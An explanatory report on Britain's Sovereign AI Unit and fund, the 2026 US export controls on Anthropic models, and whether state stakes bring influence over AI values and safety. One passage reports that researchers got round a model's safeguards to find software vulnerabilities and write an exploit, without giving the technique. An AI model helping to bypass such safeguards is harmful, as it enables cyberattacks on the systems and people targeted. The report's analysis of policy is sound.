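# Sovereign AI units and national influence over the values, safety and governance of AI

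## What a sovereign AI unit is and what the UK asked of one

A sovereign AI unit is a government body that tries to give its country a stake in advanced artificial intelligence and, through that stake, a say in how AI behaves and who governs it. The United Kingdom created its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. The unit has up to £500 million to spend, and since April 2026 it has run a venture fund, also called Sovereign AI, that buys shares in young British companies and gives them time on public supercomputers.

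The idea came from Matt Clifford, a technology investor whom ministers had asked for a national AI plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI, published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in 2025. Clifford wrote that Britain should have "national champions", domestic companies that the state helps to lead the world in a strategic industry, so that it gains economically and "has influence on future AI's values, safety and governance". He wanted the state's shareholding to make money and also to give a mid-sized country some influence over the character of a technology that comes mostly from American and Chinese companies.

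### What sovereignty could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running them takes more compute, or processing power, than most countries have. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI data-centre capacity above 90 per cent, according to a July 2026 briefing from the House of Lords Library. Britain is therefore a middle power. It has real AI capability and wealth but cannot match the United States or China. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that month that the leading global companies are spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026 and that Britain is spending roughly 0.3 per cent of that, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

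Sovereign AI has no settled definition. In a March 2026 Commons debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, an MP pointed out that DSIT was still working on a definition of digital sovereignty more than a year after the unit's creation. Existing definitions differ mainly in how much control a state must have. The Tony Blair Institute's definition requires relatively little. It treats sovereignty as agency, meaning that a state can make deliberate choices about how it uses and governs AI while depending on others for much of it. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, set a somewhat stricter standard. It argued that the country must be able to influence the AI systems shaping its future, and concluded that British policy did "not yet" deliver this.

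Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, prefers the term "strategic leverage", which he described to MPs and peers in February 2026 as a ladder (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). On the first rung, a country has enough chips and other critical inputs to do anything with AI at all. On the second, it buys from several suppliers so it can bargain. On the third, it builds its own, which Narayan conceded Britain does only in parts of the supply chain, such as chip design. Only the third rung needs British companies, so a minister could accept this definition and still see little need for national champions.

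A more practical vocabulary comes from a letter that Lord Leong, a government whip, sent to the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron. Leong (2025) gave the unit's mission as building Britain's ability to "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI capabilities. (The letter bears the date 19 January 2025, almost certainly a slip for 2026. Leong wrote that the unit had begun "a year ago", when on the printed date Clifford's proposal was six days old. He also cited the £500 million, which came from the 2025 Spending Review, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025), and in January that review was still to come.)

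A country has access to a model when its firms, hospitals and officials can use it. It has influence when it can change how somebody else makes or governs the model, and control when it can make those decisions itself. A country can easily have one of these without another. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, controls that copy but may have no influence on the developer's next model. Another government can also cut off access, as the US did in 2026 when it briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models.

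### The Action Plan's argument

Forty-nine of Clifford's fifty recommendations deal with data centres, data, skills, regulation and the use of AI in business and public services. He assumed that most advanced economies would soon do much the same, so in section 3 he went further and argued that Britain "must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker", which he took to require British companies at the frontier. His argument needs four premises, though he did not number them.

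1. AI will be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security, perhaps by 2029. Clifford's evidence is a trend. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times the compute of those of 2019, he expected similar growth over the next five years, and he made the premise conditional on progress continuing at that rate. Growth and productivity statistics can test the economic half. On security, the American export controls suggest that at least one government already believes it.

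2. Whoever builds these systems decides what values they reflect and how safe they are. What Clifford actually wrote is that the people and countries who make such decisions will have huge influence over our lives; the step from deciding to building is an inference. Evidence about who sets a model's behaviour in practice would test it. If regulators, large customers or the developer's home government can overrule the developer, a country might get a say without building anything, or build and still get none. Google DeepMind is an awkward case here. Clifford counted it among Britain's "local AI winners", yet its parent company is American.

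3. The market alone will not produce a British challenger, at least in the next two or three years, because the leaders are too far ahead. Private funding tests this one. By April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had taken about 80 per cent of all the money that companies on Forbes's list of fifty promising AI firms had raised, the House of Lords Library notes, and Britain had a single company on the list. Narayan could point to a $1.5 billion round for Wayve, a British self-driving company. But Wayve does not compete with the frontier labs in general-purpose models, so the premise has held up.

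4. A state that holds a stake gains influence. Clifford offered no evidence for this. The terms of the unit's shareholdings and agreements could supply some, and so could a documented case of a developer changing a model because the British state had a stake in the company. The natural comparison is with influence that costs no equity. In June 2026 the government told the Lords that AISI, its AI Security Institute, had early access to two Anthropic models and used it to identify risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI is a testing body and buys no shares.

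The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Clifford comes closest to supporting it when he cites two precedents. Creating national champions, he wrote, would take something closer to Japan's MITI or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s than to the "invisible hand". MITI, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, steered credit and licences for foreign technology towards the Japanese industries it favoured. The Singaporean board mostly courted foreign multinationals. Both have a reputation for producing growth, though economists still argue about how much of Japan's was due to MITI. Neither had the job of deciding how its companies' products should behave once sold, and a country that hosts a foreign company's factory usually has little influence over its head office. The precedents are therefore evidence about whether a state can create a champion, but not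 about whether having one would give the state influence.

Recommendation 50 is the unit itself, with a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI". It could help entrepreneurs to start companies, back existing start-ups or do deals with firms already at the frontier. Clifford wanted the state to offer these companies five things:

- direct investment, including joint ventures
- sites for data centres in the UK, and guaranteed compute in allied countries
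- access to the most valuable public datasets and research
- help in bringing talent from overseas, including headhunting founders and their teams
- close collaboration with the national security community

Clifford's plan has one sentence on what Britain should get in exchange, which says the unit should secure economic upside from frontier AI and influence on its governance. He named no mechanism for this, such as a board seat, a veto, a right to test models or a clause about how a model treats British users. He opened the plan with influence on values, safety and governance, but in recommendation 50 he asked for influence on governance only.

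As a fallback, he called the whole effort an "asymmetric bet". If AI stalls, Britain still benefits from today's models and from its investment in infrastructure and talent. If AI keeps improving, a stake could decide whether Britain shapes the technology or watches others do it. This is a good argument for data centres and training, but a weaker one for buying shares in frontier companies, which would presumably lose much of their value in a stall. It also assumes that the stake brings influence.

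### Values, safety and governance

Clifford's three objects of influence are easy to run together, and a government could win one without the others.

A model's values are the priorities and judgements it shows in what it says, refuses and does. The UK would influence those values if, for example, British officials asked a developer to change how its model handles questions about assisted dying, and the developer rewrote the instructions it trains the model to follow. Anyone could check the result by asking the model the same questions before and after the change. British spelling and accurate advice about the NHS would not count as influence over values, because they are localisation, which a developer who wants British customers will do unasked. It would also matter whether the change reached users everywhere or only those in Britain.

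Safety concerns harm from people misusing a model, from the model failing, or from the model acting against its operators' intentions. A government would influence safety if, for example, it led a developer to postpone a release, repair a safeguard or drop a feature it would otherwise have shipped. Even a good government report has no influence if the developer ignores it.

Governance covers who makes decisions, under what rules, and who is accountable for the results. Observable changes would include a seat on a company's board, a statutory duty, a binding contract term, or an international standard that began as a British proposal. Influence over governance can exist for years before it changes a model's answers, so its value is harder to assess than that of influence over values or safety, though it is easier to announce.

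In every case someone also has to show that Britain caused the change. Developers revise their models constantly, for reasons of their own.

### From the plan to a venture fund

Ministers accepted recommendation 50 on the day Clifford's plan came out. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), they observed that a few companies were set to "wield outsized global influence" and promised a body to support national champions at the frontier. They repeated four of Clifford's five offers to companies but left out direct investment, which was funded later in the year. Their answer on recommendation 50 contains nothing about influence over values or safety. They dealt with safety separately from the new body, under recommendation 23, where they agreed to support AISI, said they intended to make it a statutory body, and promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful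 models.

The aim of influence did survive for a while in a weaker form. One of three aims that the House of Lords Library lists for the unit is to make Britain the partner of choice for frontier AI companies, so that it has reliable access to the technology and influence over its development. Leong's formula has the same ambition and adds control. In the same letter, though, Leong said the unit's focus was "firmly" on promising British companies. He cited investments of £8 million in OpenBind, a drug-discovery data project, and £5 million in a fellowship in AI for science. Neither gives the state influence over a frontier model. DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), lists similar achievements for the unit. DSIT did claim influence over how people evaluate and control advanced systems, but it gave the credit to AISI.

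The fund opened on 16 April 2026. In its press release, the UK government compared it to "a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state" and said that Britain would "shape the AI revolution", a phrase that could include values and safety but doesn't commit anyone to them. The fund describes its purpose more narrowly. Sovereign AI's *Our mission* page gives the purpose as supporting the best British founders in building globally leading AI companies. Its strategy post *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), published in May, describes backing founders as the fund's "single mission".

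The criteria for success match the fund's remit. Ministers will judge it by how well it grows and anchors strategically significant companies in the UK, mobilises private capital and strengthens the wider AI ecosystem, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. None of these criteria covers whether the fund gains, or even seeks, influence over a model's values. An independent committee makes nearly all the investment decisions.

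Some traces of the original promise remain. On its home page, Sovereign AI lists six priority sectors that it expects to define how people build, deploy and govern AI. Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026) records that when a parliamentarian asked in February 2026 about start-ups working on AI safety and governance, the minister pointed to the unit's funding. The UK government has also announced a competition in which the unit will be an early customer for British technology, including tools that test the security of AI agents. If British testing tools became standard, the UK might gain influence through the market for safety products, but Clifford described a different route.

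Only one description of the unit mentions values, and an outside analyst wrote it. *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, links the unit to agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to advance responsible development "aligned with UK values". The unit's own mission statement does not include that phrase.

The government now uses the word "stake" more loosely than Clifford did. He meant something that would bring returns and influence. The government has since applied the word to partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, which are meant to keep those companies invested in Britain. In June 2026 it told the Lords that the fund would give the country a stake in a world economy transformed by AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). A stake in that broad sense need not bring influence. Daws's *Council for Science and Technology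 urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (2026) reports that by October the Council, which advises the government, was urging ministers to write such a plan. It warned that without one Britain risked becoming a high-value AI customer, or a "taker" in Clifford's terms.

### Who runs the unit now

Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and AISI go to the Cabinet Office, and the business department becomes a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The fact sheet does not name the unit, but Ruth Anderson, a parliamentary secretary, told the Lords that it would go to DBIST, Computer Weekly reported. This is consistent with a ministerial letter in September that gave DBIST responsibility for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, as reported in Koopman's *Government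 admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). When the fund backed the chip designer Fractile in November, DBIST, the Cabinet Office and the British Business Bank announced it jointly in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (Cabinet Office, 2026). So the unit sits in DBIST, while the Cabinet Office sets AI strategy.

This affects Clifford's bargain because two departments would now have to agree to it. Until July 2026, one secretary of state was responsible for both the body that invests in AI companies and the body that tests models. That minister could in principle have offered a developer compute, for example, in return for giving the testers earlier access. Such a deal is still possible, since Narayan serves in both departments and attends Cabinet, and Lord Vallance chairs an AI Taskforce that drives overall strategy.

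### Comparable bodies abroad

In 2024, Samuele Fratini and colleagues published a classification of digital sovereignty models, which the House of Lords Library summarises. In their "state-based" model, a government builds up leading domestic companies and then sends them abroad to compete and spread its influence. Section 3 of Clifford's plan comes close to this model, although Fratini's group had placed Britain with Canada and Australia among countries that balance state control against competition.

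The European Union relies more on rules. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act. The cloud and AI act would create a single EU-wide framework for assessing how sovereign a cloud or AI service is, and a mechanism for public bodies to adopt it. The Commission's stated aims include protecting citizens' rights and democratic processes, which is closer to Clifford's opening promise than anything in the British fund's mission. But such a framework affects what European governments buy, and a developer with enough customers elsewhere could leave its model unchanged.

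Canada and India also spend public money on AI, at different points in the supply chain. Canada's 2024 Sovereign AI Compute Strategy puts up to C$2 billion into computing capacity for Canadian researchers and companies, while a separate institute handles safety. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission the same year, with more than ₹10,300 crore for subsidised compute, datasets, start-ups and home-grown models. One of the mission's seven components is "Safe and Trusted AI", so the programme that funds national models also has safety in its mandate.

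## The risk of losing access to foreign models

Most of the frontier models that British firms and public bodies use come from American companies, and the US government can order those companies to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026. MPs concluded that Britain needs a plan for its own AI capability, and supporters of sovereign AI now routinely cite the episode.

### How a government can switch off a model abroad

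Frontier developers mostly sell access to hosted models, which run in data centres that the developer owns or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer keeps the trained parameters. If the developer's government later bans exports, customers have no copy of the model to keep using, unlike a factory that has already bought a foreign machine tool.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. It sends the developer a directive, and the developer must disable access for the users it covers or face penalties. Those users' requests then fail, and so does any software they have built on the model, unless it can switch to another one. The US government doesn't need the cooperation of the customer's government and doesn't have to give notice. Buying through an intermediary doesn't help much. After the June order, Anthropic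 had to re-enable one of its models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The US can also act against the customer. It keeps an "entity list" of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. In a March 2026 debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a speaker warned that listing a British company would immediately cut it off from American cloud services, software and AI tools. Or the US government can simply ask a developer to hold a model back, as it asked OpenAI to do later in June.

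### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the directive did not require it to cut off. Its other models stayed available. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) called the directive the first export control to target specific AI models.

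The letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it.

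The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to an unnamed source cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). If so, Anthropic's tests address only part of the government's case. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the general argument for export controls, which is that widely exported technology tends to reach China and Russia, and that leaks matter more now that the US has a capable competitor.

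On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its other partners, including those abroad. Allied governments had no special protection. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Canada had gained access to Mythos only in June.

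Anthropic made one technical change before Fable 5 came back. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company made promises about future models too:

- expanded early access for US agencies to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
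- prompt notice to the government of serious jailbreaks, meaning techniques for getting round a model's safeguards
- staff and compute for joint research and government testing
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which, if any, the government made a condition of lifting the order.

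Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) paraphrased this as Fable now having "alignment" with US interests, which would suggest that the government had vetted the model's values. Lutnick's wording seems more likely to mean agreement between agencies. Anthropic described only one change to the model's behaviour, the classifier.

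OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company released the model on 26 June to about 20 partners approved by the US government. The German broadcaster DW also reported that OpenAI limited the release in response to a request. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared the model on 8 July after further testing, and that OpenAI released it to the public the next day. British users lost no existing access, and most Americans waited just as long for the new model.

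Delays of that kind could become routine. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, expects more rules on releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law. The legal publication Lawfare also called on Congress to set standards. Such a law would make restrictions easier to predict, but not necessarily less common. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects that without one, any administration will still be able to use the export order against any developer.

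### What MPs and Oxford researchers concluded

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) came out on 7 July, a week after the US lifted the controls. The committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access to technology. It particularly criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which Narayan favours. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the MPs used the June restrictions to show where that idea falls short. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told the Commons that the ban had proved there was "a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

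The MPs also revisited "own, collaborate, access", a framework the previous Conservative government had used to sort critical technologies. Under "own", Britain develops and produces a technology itself. Under "collaborate", it contributes something distinctive to work with other countries, and under "access" it acquires the technology from elsewhere through deals and relationships. The committee thought the framework a useful start but found that the government applied it too broadly to guide decisions. For example, Britain could sensibly own some chip designs, collaborate on testing and buy access to frontier models, so a single label for AI would give officials little guidance. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that an earlier parliamentary committee had already asked ministers to explain what the framework meant. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access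 ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that the Labour government had not referred to it in any publication.

Keir Starmer, then outgoing prime minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment, because it would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The MPs replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China and was leaving British companies uninformed. They are surely right about the broad picture, since everyone knows who makes the leading models. A list of which hospital or defence systems would fail first is more sensitive, and the MPs suggested sharing that kind of information in a confidential briefing to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

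Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee asking the government to define technology sovereignty, including the balance between domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances. The committee then wanted the government to map its dependencies and use the results to guide investment and purchasing, but it did not call for a British frontier model. The inquiry had opened in April 2025 and concentrated on health, quantum technology and space, so the June restrictions were a late, vivid example in a broader study. By August, after DSIT had closed, MPs were pressing the new government for its science plans, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

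Researchers from Oxford had briefed parliamentarians the day before the committee published. They estimated that Britain hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The second figure depends a good deal on what counts as sovereign control, but it is low because foreign cloud companies run most of the machines through a control plane, the software that starts, assigns and manages them. Amro Awad, an engineer in the group, warned that servers in Britain could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

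The group proposed that Britain take sovereign control of the compute behind critical national functions and develop frontier AI in a consortium with other middle powers. It doubts that any middle power could reach the frontier alone, so its views are hard to cite in support of a purely national model.

### Comparing the fallbacks

A government or company that wants to keep working through a cut-off has four main options.

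| Fallback | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | Current service and future versions | Tasks that need a better foreign model |
| Stored open-weight model | The version already downloaded | Later improvements, and tasks beyond that version |
| Several suppliers | Service when one supplier stops | Orders that cover every supplier in a country |
| Contractual guarantees | Service or compensation when a supplier changes its commercial terms | Orders that the supplier must obey by law |

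Contracts are the weakest protection against what happened in June. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers, but an American directive forced it to stop, and a contract with a British hospital would not have released it from that directive. Information Matters counts this among the dependencies that no British contract can remove. A good contract can still help with retired models, sudden price rises and the cost of moving to another supplier, all of which are probably more common problems than export controls.

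For most of June, having several suppliers would have worked well, because customers who lost Fable 5 could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or go back to an older Claude model. From 26 June, however, the US was restricting the newest models of two leading developers at once. Using two American suppliers protects a customer from a fault or an order affecting one company, but much less from a change in US policy. Protection against a policy change requires at least one supplier outside American jurisdiction. The same Commons committee had urged ministers in June to diversify suppliers and end lock-in across the public sector (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Rewiring the state*, 2026). That report concerned suppliers such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so following it by switching from one American company to another would give little protection against export controls.

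A stored open-weight model protects against a broader American order, because the developer cannot recall someone else's copy. The holder needs computers to run it on and staff who have already tested it for the intended work. If those computers belong to an American cloud company, the holder faces the control-plane problem again. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier, but a fallback only needs to be good enough for the task. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. This was one narrow task, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally good in general.

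The advantage of a domestic model is that its developer can keep improving it during a long cut-off. It needs British-controlled compute for the same reason a stored model does, and it would probably still depend on foreign chips. The developer also has to remain British-owned, because if an American company buys it, it may end up answering to the US government as well.

The best argument for a domestic frontier model is that weaker models are not good substitutes for some tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A foreign partner that lost access to it while defending a network could have switched to a weaker model, but the attacker might still have been using one as capable as Mythos 5.

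The government has begun to set out some requirements for any fallback. Information Matters reports that on 7 July the Government Digital Service asked cloud companies for at least two fully featured regions under British jurisdiction, so that public services could move between them, and for systems that keep running when global connections are limited.

### What a fallback is worth

A simple formula helps to compare the options. A fallback is worth up to p × d × L × f a year, where

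- p is the expected number of cut-offs a year
- d is their length in days
- L is the loss per day without a fallback
- f is the share of that loss the fallback prevents.

Suppose there is one cut-off every two years (p = 0.5), each lasts eighteen days, as Anthropic's did in the June case, and each day costs Britain £20 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 18 × £20 million, or £180 million a year. A fallback that prevents 80 per cent of it (f = 0.8) is worth up to £144 million a year, before subtracting the cost of maintaining it. The frequency, daily cost and percentage prevented are invented, and a real estimate could easily differ by a factor of ten.

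Even so, the formula can be used to compare a domestic model's extra benefit with its extra cost. Suppose a second supplier and a stored open-weight model together prevent 60 per cent of the loss, which is worth £108 million a year. A domestic model that raises the share to 80 per cent adds £36 million a year. A minister should compare the extra cost of the domestic model with that £36 million, not the full £144 million.

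Longer cut-offs favour the domestic model. If cut-offs were ten times as long and ten times as rare, the formula would still give £144 million (0.05 × 180 × £20 million × 0.8). But f would change for some fallbacks, because a stored model that is nearly as good as the frontier in the first week may be well behind after six months.

How long a ban lasts depends partly on the pressure to end it. Lawfare observed that both sides wanted a quick settlement in June, the government because a prolonged ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic's inability to check nationality probably added to the pressure, because American customers lost the models too. Developers may gain that ability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish users'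 nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would then have reason to complain.

What happened in June is a poor guide to L. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, and most could return to whatever they had used the week before. An order covering every American model, issued after hospitals and banks had spent years building services on them, would cause far greater losses per day.

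The formula also leaves out threats. A government that gives way to avoid a cut-off suffers no outage, so p stays at zero even if the concession is large. In an example from outside AI, Onwurah told the Commons that Britain's pharmaceutical agreement with the US won exemptions from tariffs but appeared to involve significant commitments on core domestic policy. A credible fallback would help a government in such a negotiation even if it never used the fallback.

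### Whether protection brings influence

The June restrictions show that Washington can and will revoke allies' access. They do not show that a domestic frontier model is the best protection, since that depends on costs and on how long future cut-offs last. They also do not show that protection would bring the influence Clifford promised.

Protection arguably leads to influence. A customer who can leave can more easily ask for changes, which is why Narayan put buying from several suppliers on the second rung of his ladder. The R Street Institute thinks the June order will encourage countries to build their own AI or find other partners. If enough of them do, American developers will have more reason to listen to foreign customers, and Washington will lose more by cutting them off. But Britain is one customer among many, and a threat to leave works best on decisions that the developer is free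 to make, which the most important decision in June was not.

Britain's AISI joined American officials and private groups in testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But after the directive, the US government worked with Anthropic on the new classifier and approved the model's return. A British fallback would have kept British users working during those eighteen days. It would not have given British officials a say in what the classifier blocked, although British users got the stricter version too.

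## What public investment in AI companies buys

Clifford expected that owning part of AI companies would give Britain some influence over how they build AI. The Sovereign AI fund has bought shares in at least eight companies. It takes small stakes on ordinary commercial terms, and its published offer to founders does not give the fund a say in how a model behaves.

### How the fund invests

Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they don't pick the companies. The managing partner, a civil servant, chairs a committee that approves individual investments up to a set limit. The committee gets its authority from the board of British Technology Investments Ltd, the government-owned company through which the fund invests. The committee reports monthly to that board and to a separate strategy board, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament.

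The fund judges companies mainly on their commercial potential. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) quotes James Wise, who chairs the fund, as saying at the launch that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". The fund also ran an open competition for free supercomputer time and scored applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for compute.

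The current upper limit on an investment is £10 million. Boardwave (2026), a network for software founders, gave a cap of £20 million in April, but the fund's May strategy lowered it to £10 million, and Sovereign AI's home page still gave a range of £1 million to £10 million in December. Exceptions seem possible, since the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes that range as typical and adds that "every company's circumstances will be different".

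The fund has grown to more than £600 million, according to its home page. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an extra £60 million in October. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put the Budget increase at £140 million, which fits the current total better.

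The fund invests beside private investors and matches their terms. In practice this probably means that it buys the same class of share at the same price as everyone else in a funding round. What it adds is a set of benefits that only a government can provide:

- up to 1 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's use of one AI chip) on public supercomputers
- ten free visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day, and refunds of other visa costs
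- help with access to public data, and grants for new datasets and automated laboratories
- a chance to sell to the government, through a scheme worth up to £100 million

The grants range from £1 million to £9 million, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, but the first round had £9 million in total, enough for only one grant of the maximum size. The contracts scheme opened with four problems for companies to work on, including NHS productivity and AI for the armed forces. Suppliers keep their intellectual property, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

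Several companies gave the fund a right of first refusal in return for supercomputer time. This lets the fund take up an investment in a company before the company offers it to someone else. The right helps taxpayers share in the profits if the company does well, but it gives the fund no part in running the company.

### What the fund owns

These are seven of the companies in which the fund holds shares, with the figures that the government and its development bank have published.

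| Company | What it is building | Round the fund joined | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that lets different kinds of chip work together | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns from its own experience | $1.1 billion | Not stated |
| Isomorphic Labs | AI for designing medicines | Not stated | Not stated |
| OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Nine figures | Over $1 billion |
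| Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry, based on the laws of physics | Eight figures | Not stated |
| Fractile | Chips for AI | Over £500 million | Over £5 billion |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing defence AI | $70 million | $450 million |

The fund does not disclose the size of its investments, which it says is commercially sensitive. The only public money with a disclosed amount is the $20 million that the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Ineffable alongside the fund. That is less than 2 per cent of the round, in which Google, Nvidia and Sequoia also invested.

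None of the seven makes a general-purpose frontier model like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Fractile and OLIX make hardware, and Callosum makes the software to coordinate it. Potential Sciences, which received supercomputer time as well as cash, uses quantum chemistry to produce data for drug design (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). Isomorphic is also a specialist. It is a London company, as the UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* presents it, but Alphabet, Google's parent, set it up.

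Ineffable is the closest to a frontier lab. Its founder, David Silver, led the reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind, and he wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge by acting and observing the results instead of imitating human data. The British Business Bank calls Ineffable a superintelligence company. Such a system would pick up fewer norms from human writing, so its behaviour would depend more on the goals its designers rewarded. If the British state wanted a say in a model's values, that say would probably matter most at Ineffable.

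Six other companies have received supercomputer time but, at first, no investment. Odyssey builds "world models" that learn from images and sound, Prima Mente and Twig Bio work on biology, Doubleword helps organisations run models on their own systems, and Cursive is developing agents that improve with use. Cosine calls itself a frontier lab, but it too sells to a specialist market, making coding agents for defence and regulated industries.

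The director of The New Contract, a campaign group, wrote in the New Statesman that freedom of information responses showed that more than one in three of the companies backed by the fund were American-owned. The fund's rules allow this. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) counts a company as anchored in Britain if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff are there, and it doesn't require British ownership. But ownership could matter a great deal if the US government issued another order like the one in June.

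### What gives an investor a say

Directors run a company, and they or the managers they appoint decide when a model is ready to release. Shareholders have power mainly because they choose the directors. In a British company with one vote per share, the Companies Act 2006 sets the main thresholds for shareholders' powers.

| Share of the votes | What the holder can do alone |
|---|---|
| Any | Vote at general meetings |
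| 5 per cent | Require the directors to call a general meeting |
| More than 25 per cent | Block changes to the company's constitution |
| More than 50 per cent | Appoint and remove directors |

Investors in start-ups usually negotiate for more than this. A lead investor may get a seat on the board, and a smaller one may get the right to send an observer or see the accounts. To protect their money, investors also commonly reserve a veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares. A lawyer could easily draft a similar veto over releasing a model before AISI has tested it, though the other investors might well object.

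A golden share gives a government power over a company without requiring it to invest. It is a single share, often worth almost nothing, that carries a veto over specified decisions. Britain still holds golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce that limit foreign ownership. In 2025 the US government took one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, according to TLT's *AI sovereignty and the Intel precedent*. It invested nothing in US Steel but gained far more formal power there than at Intel, where it paid $8.9 billion the same year for about 10 per cent of the company, took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

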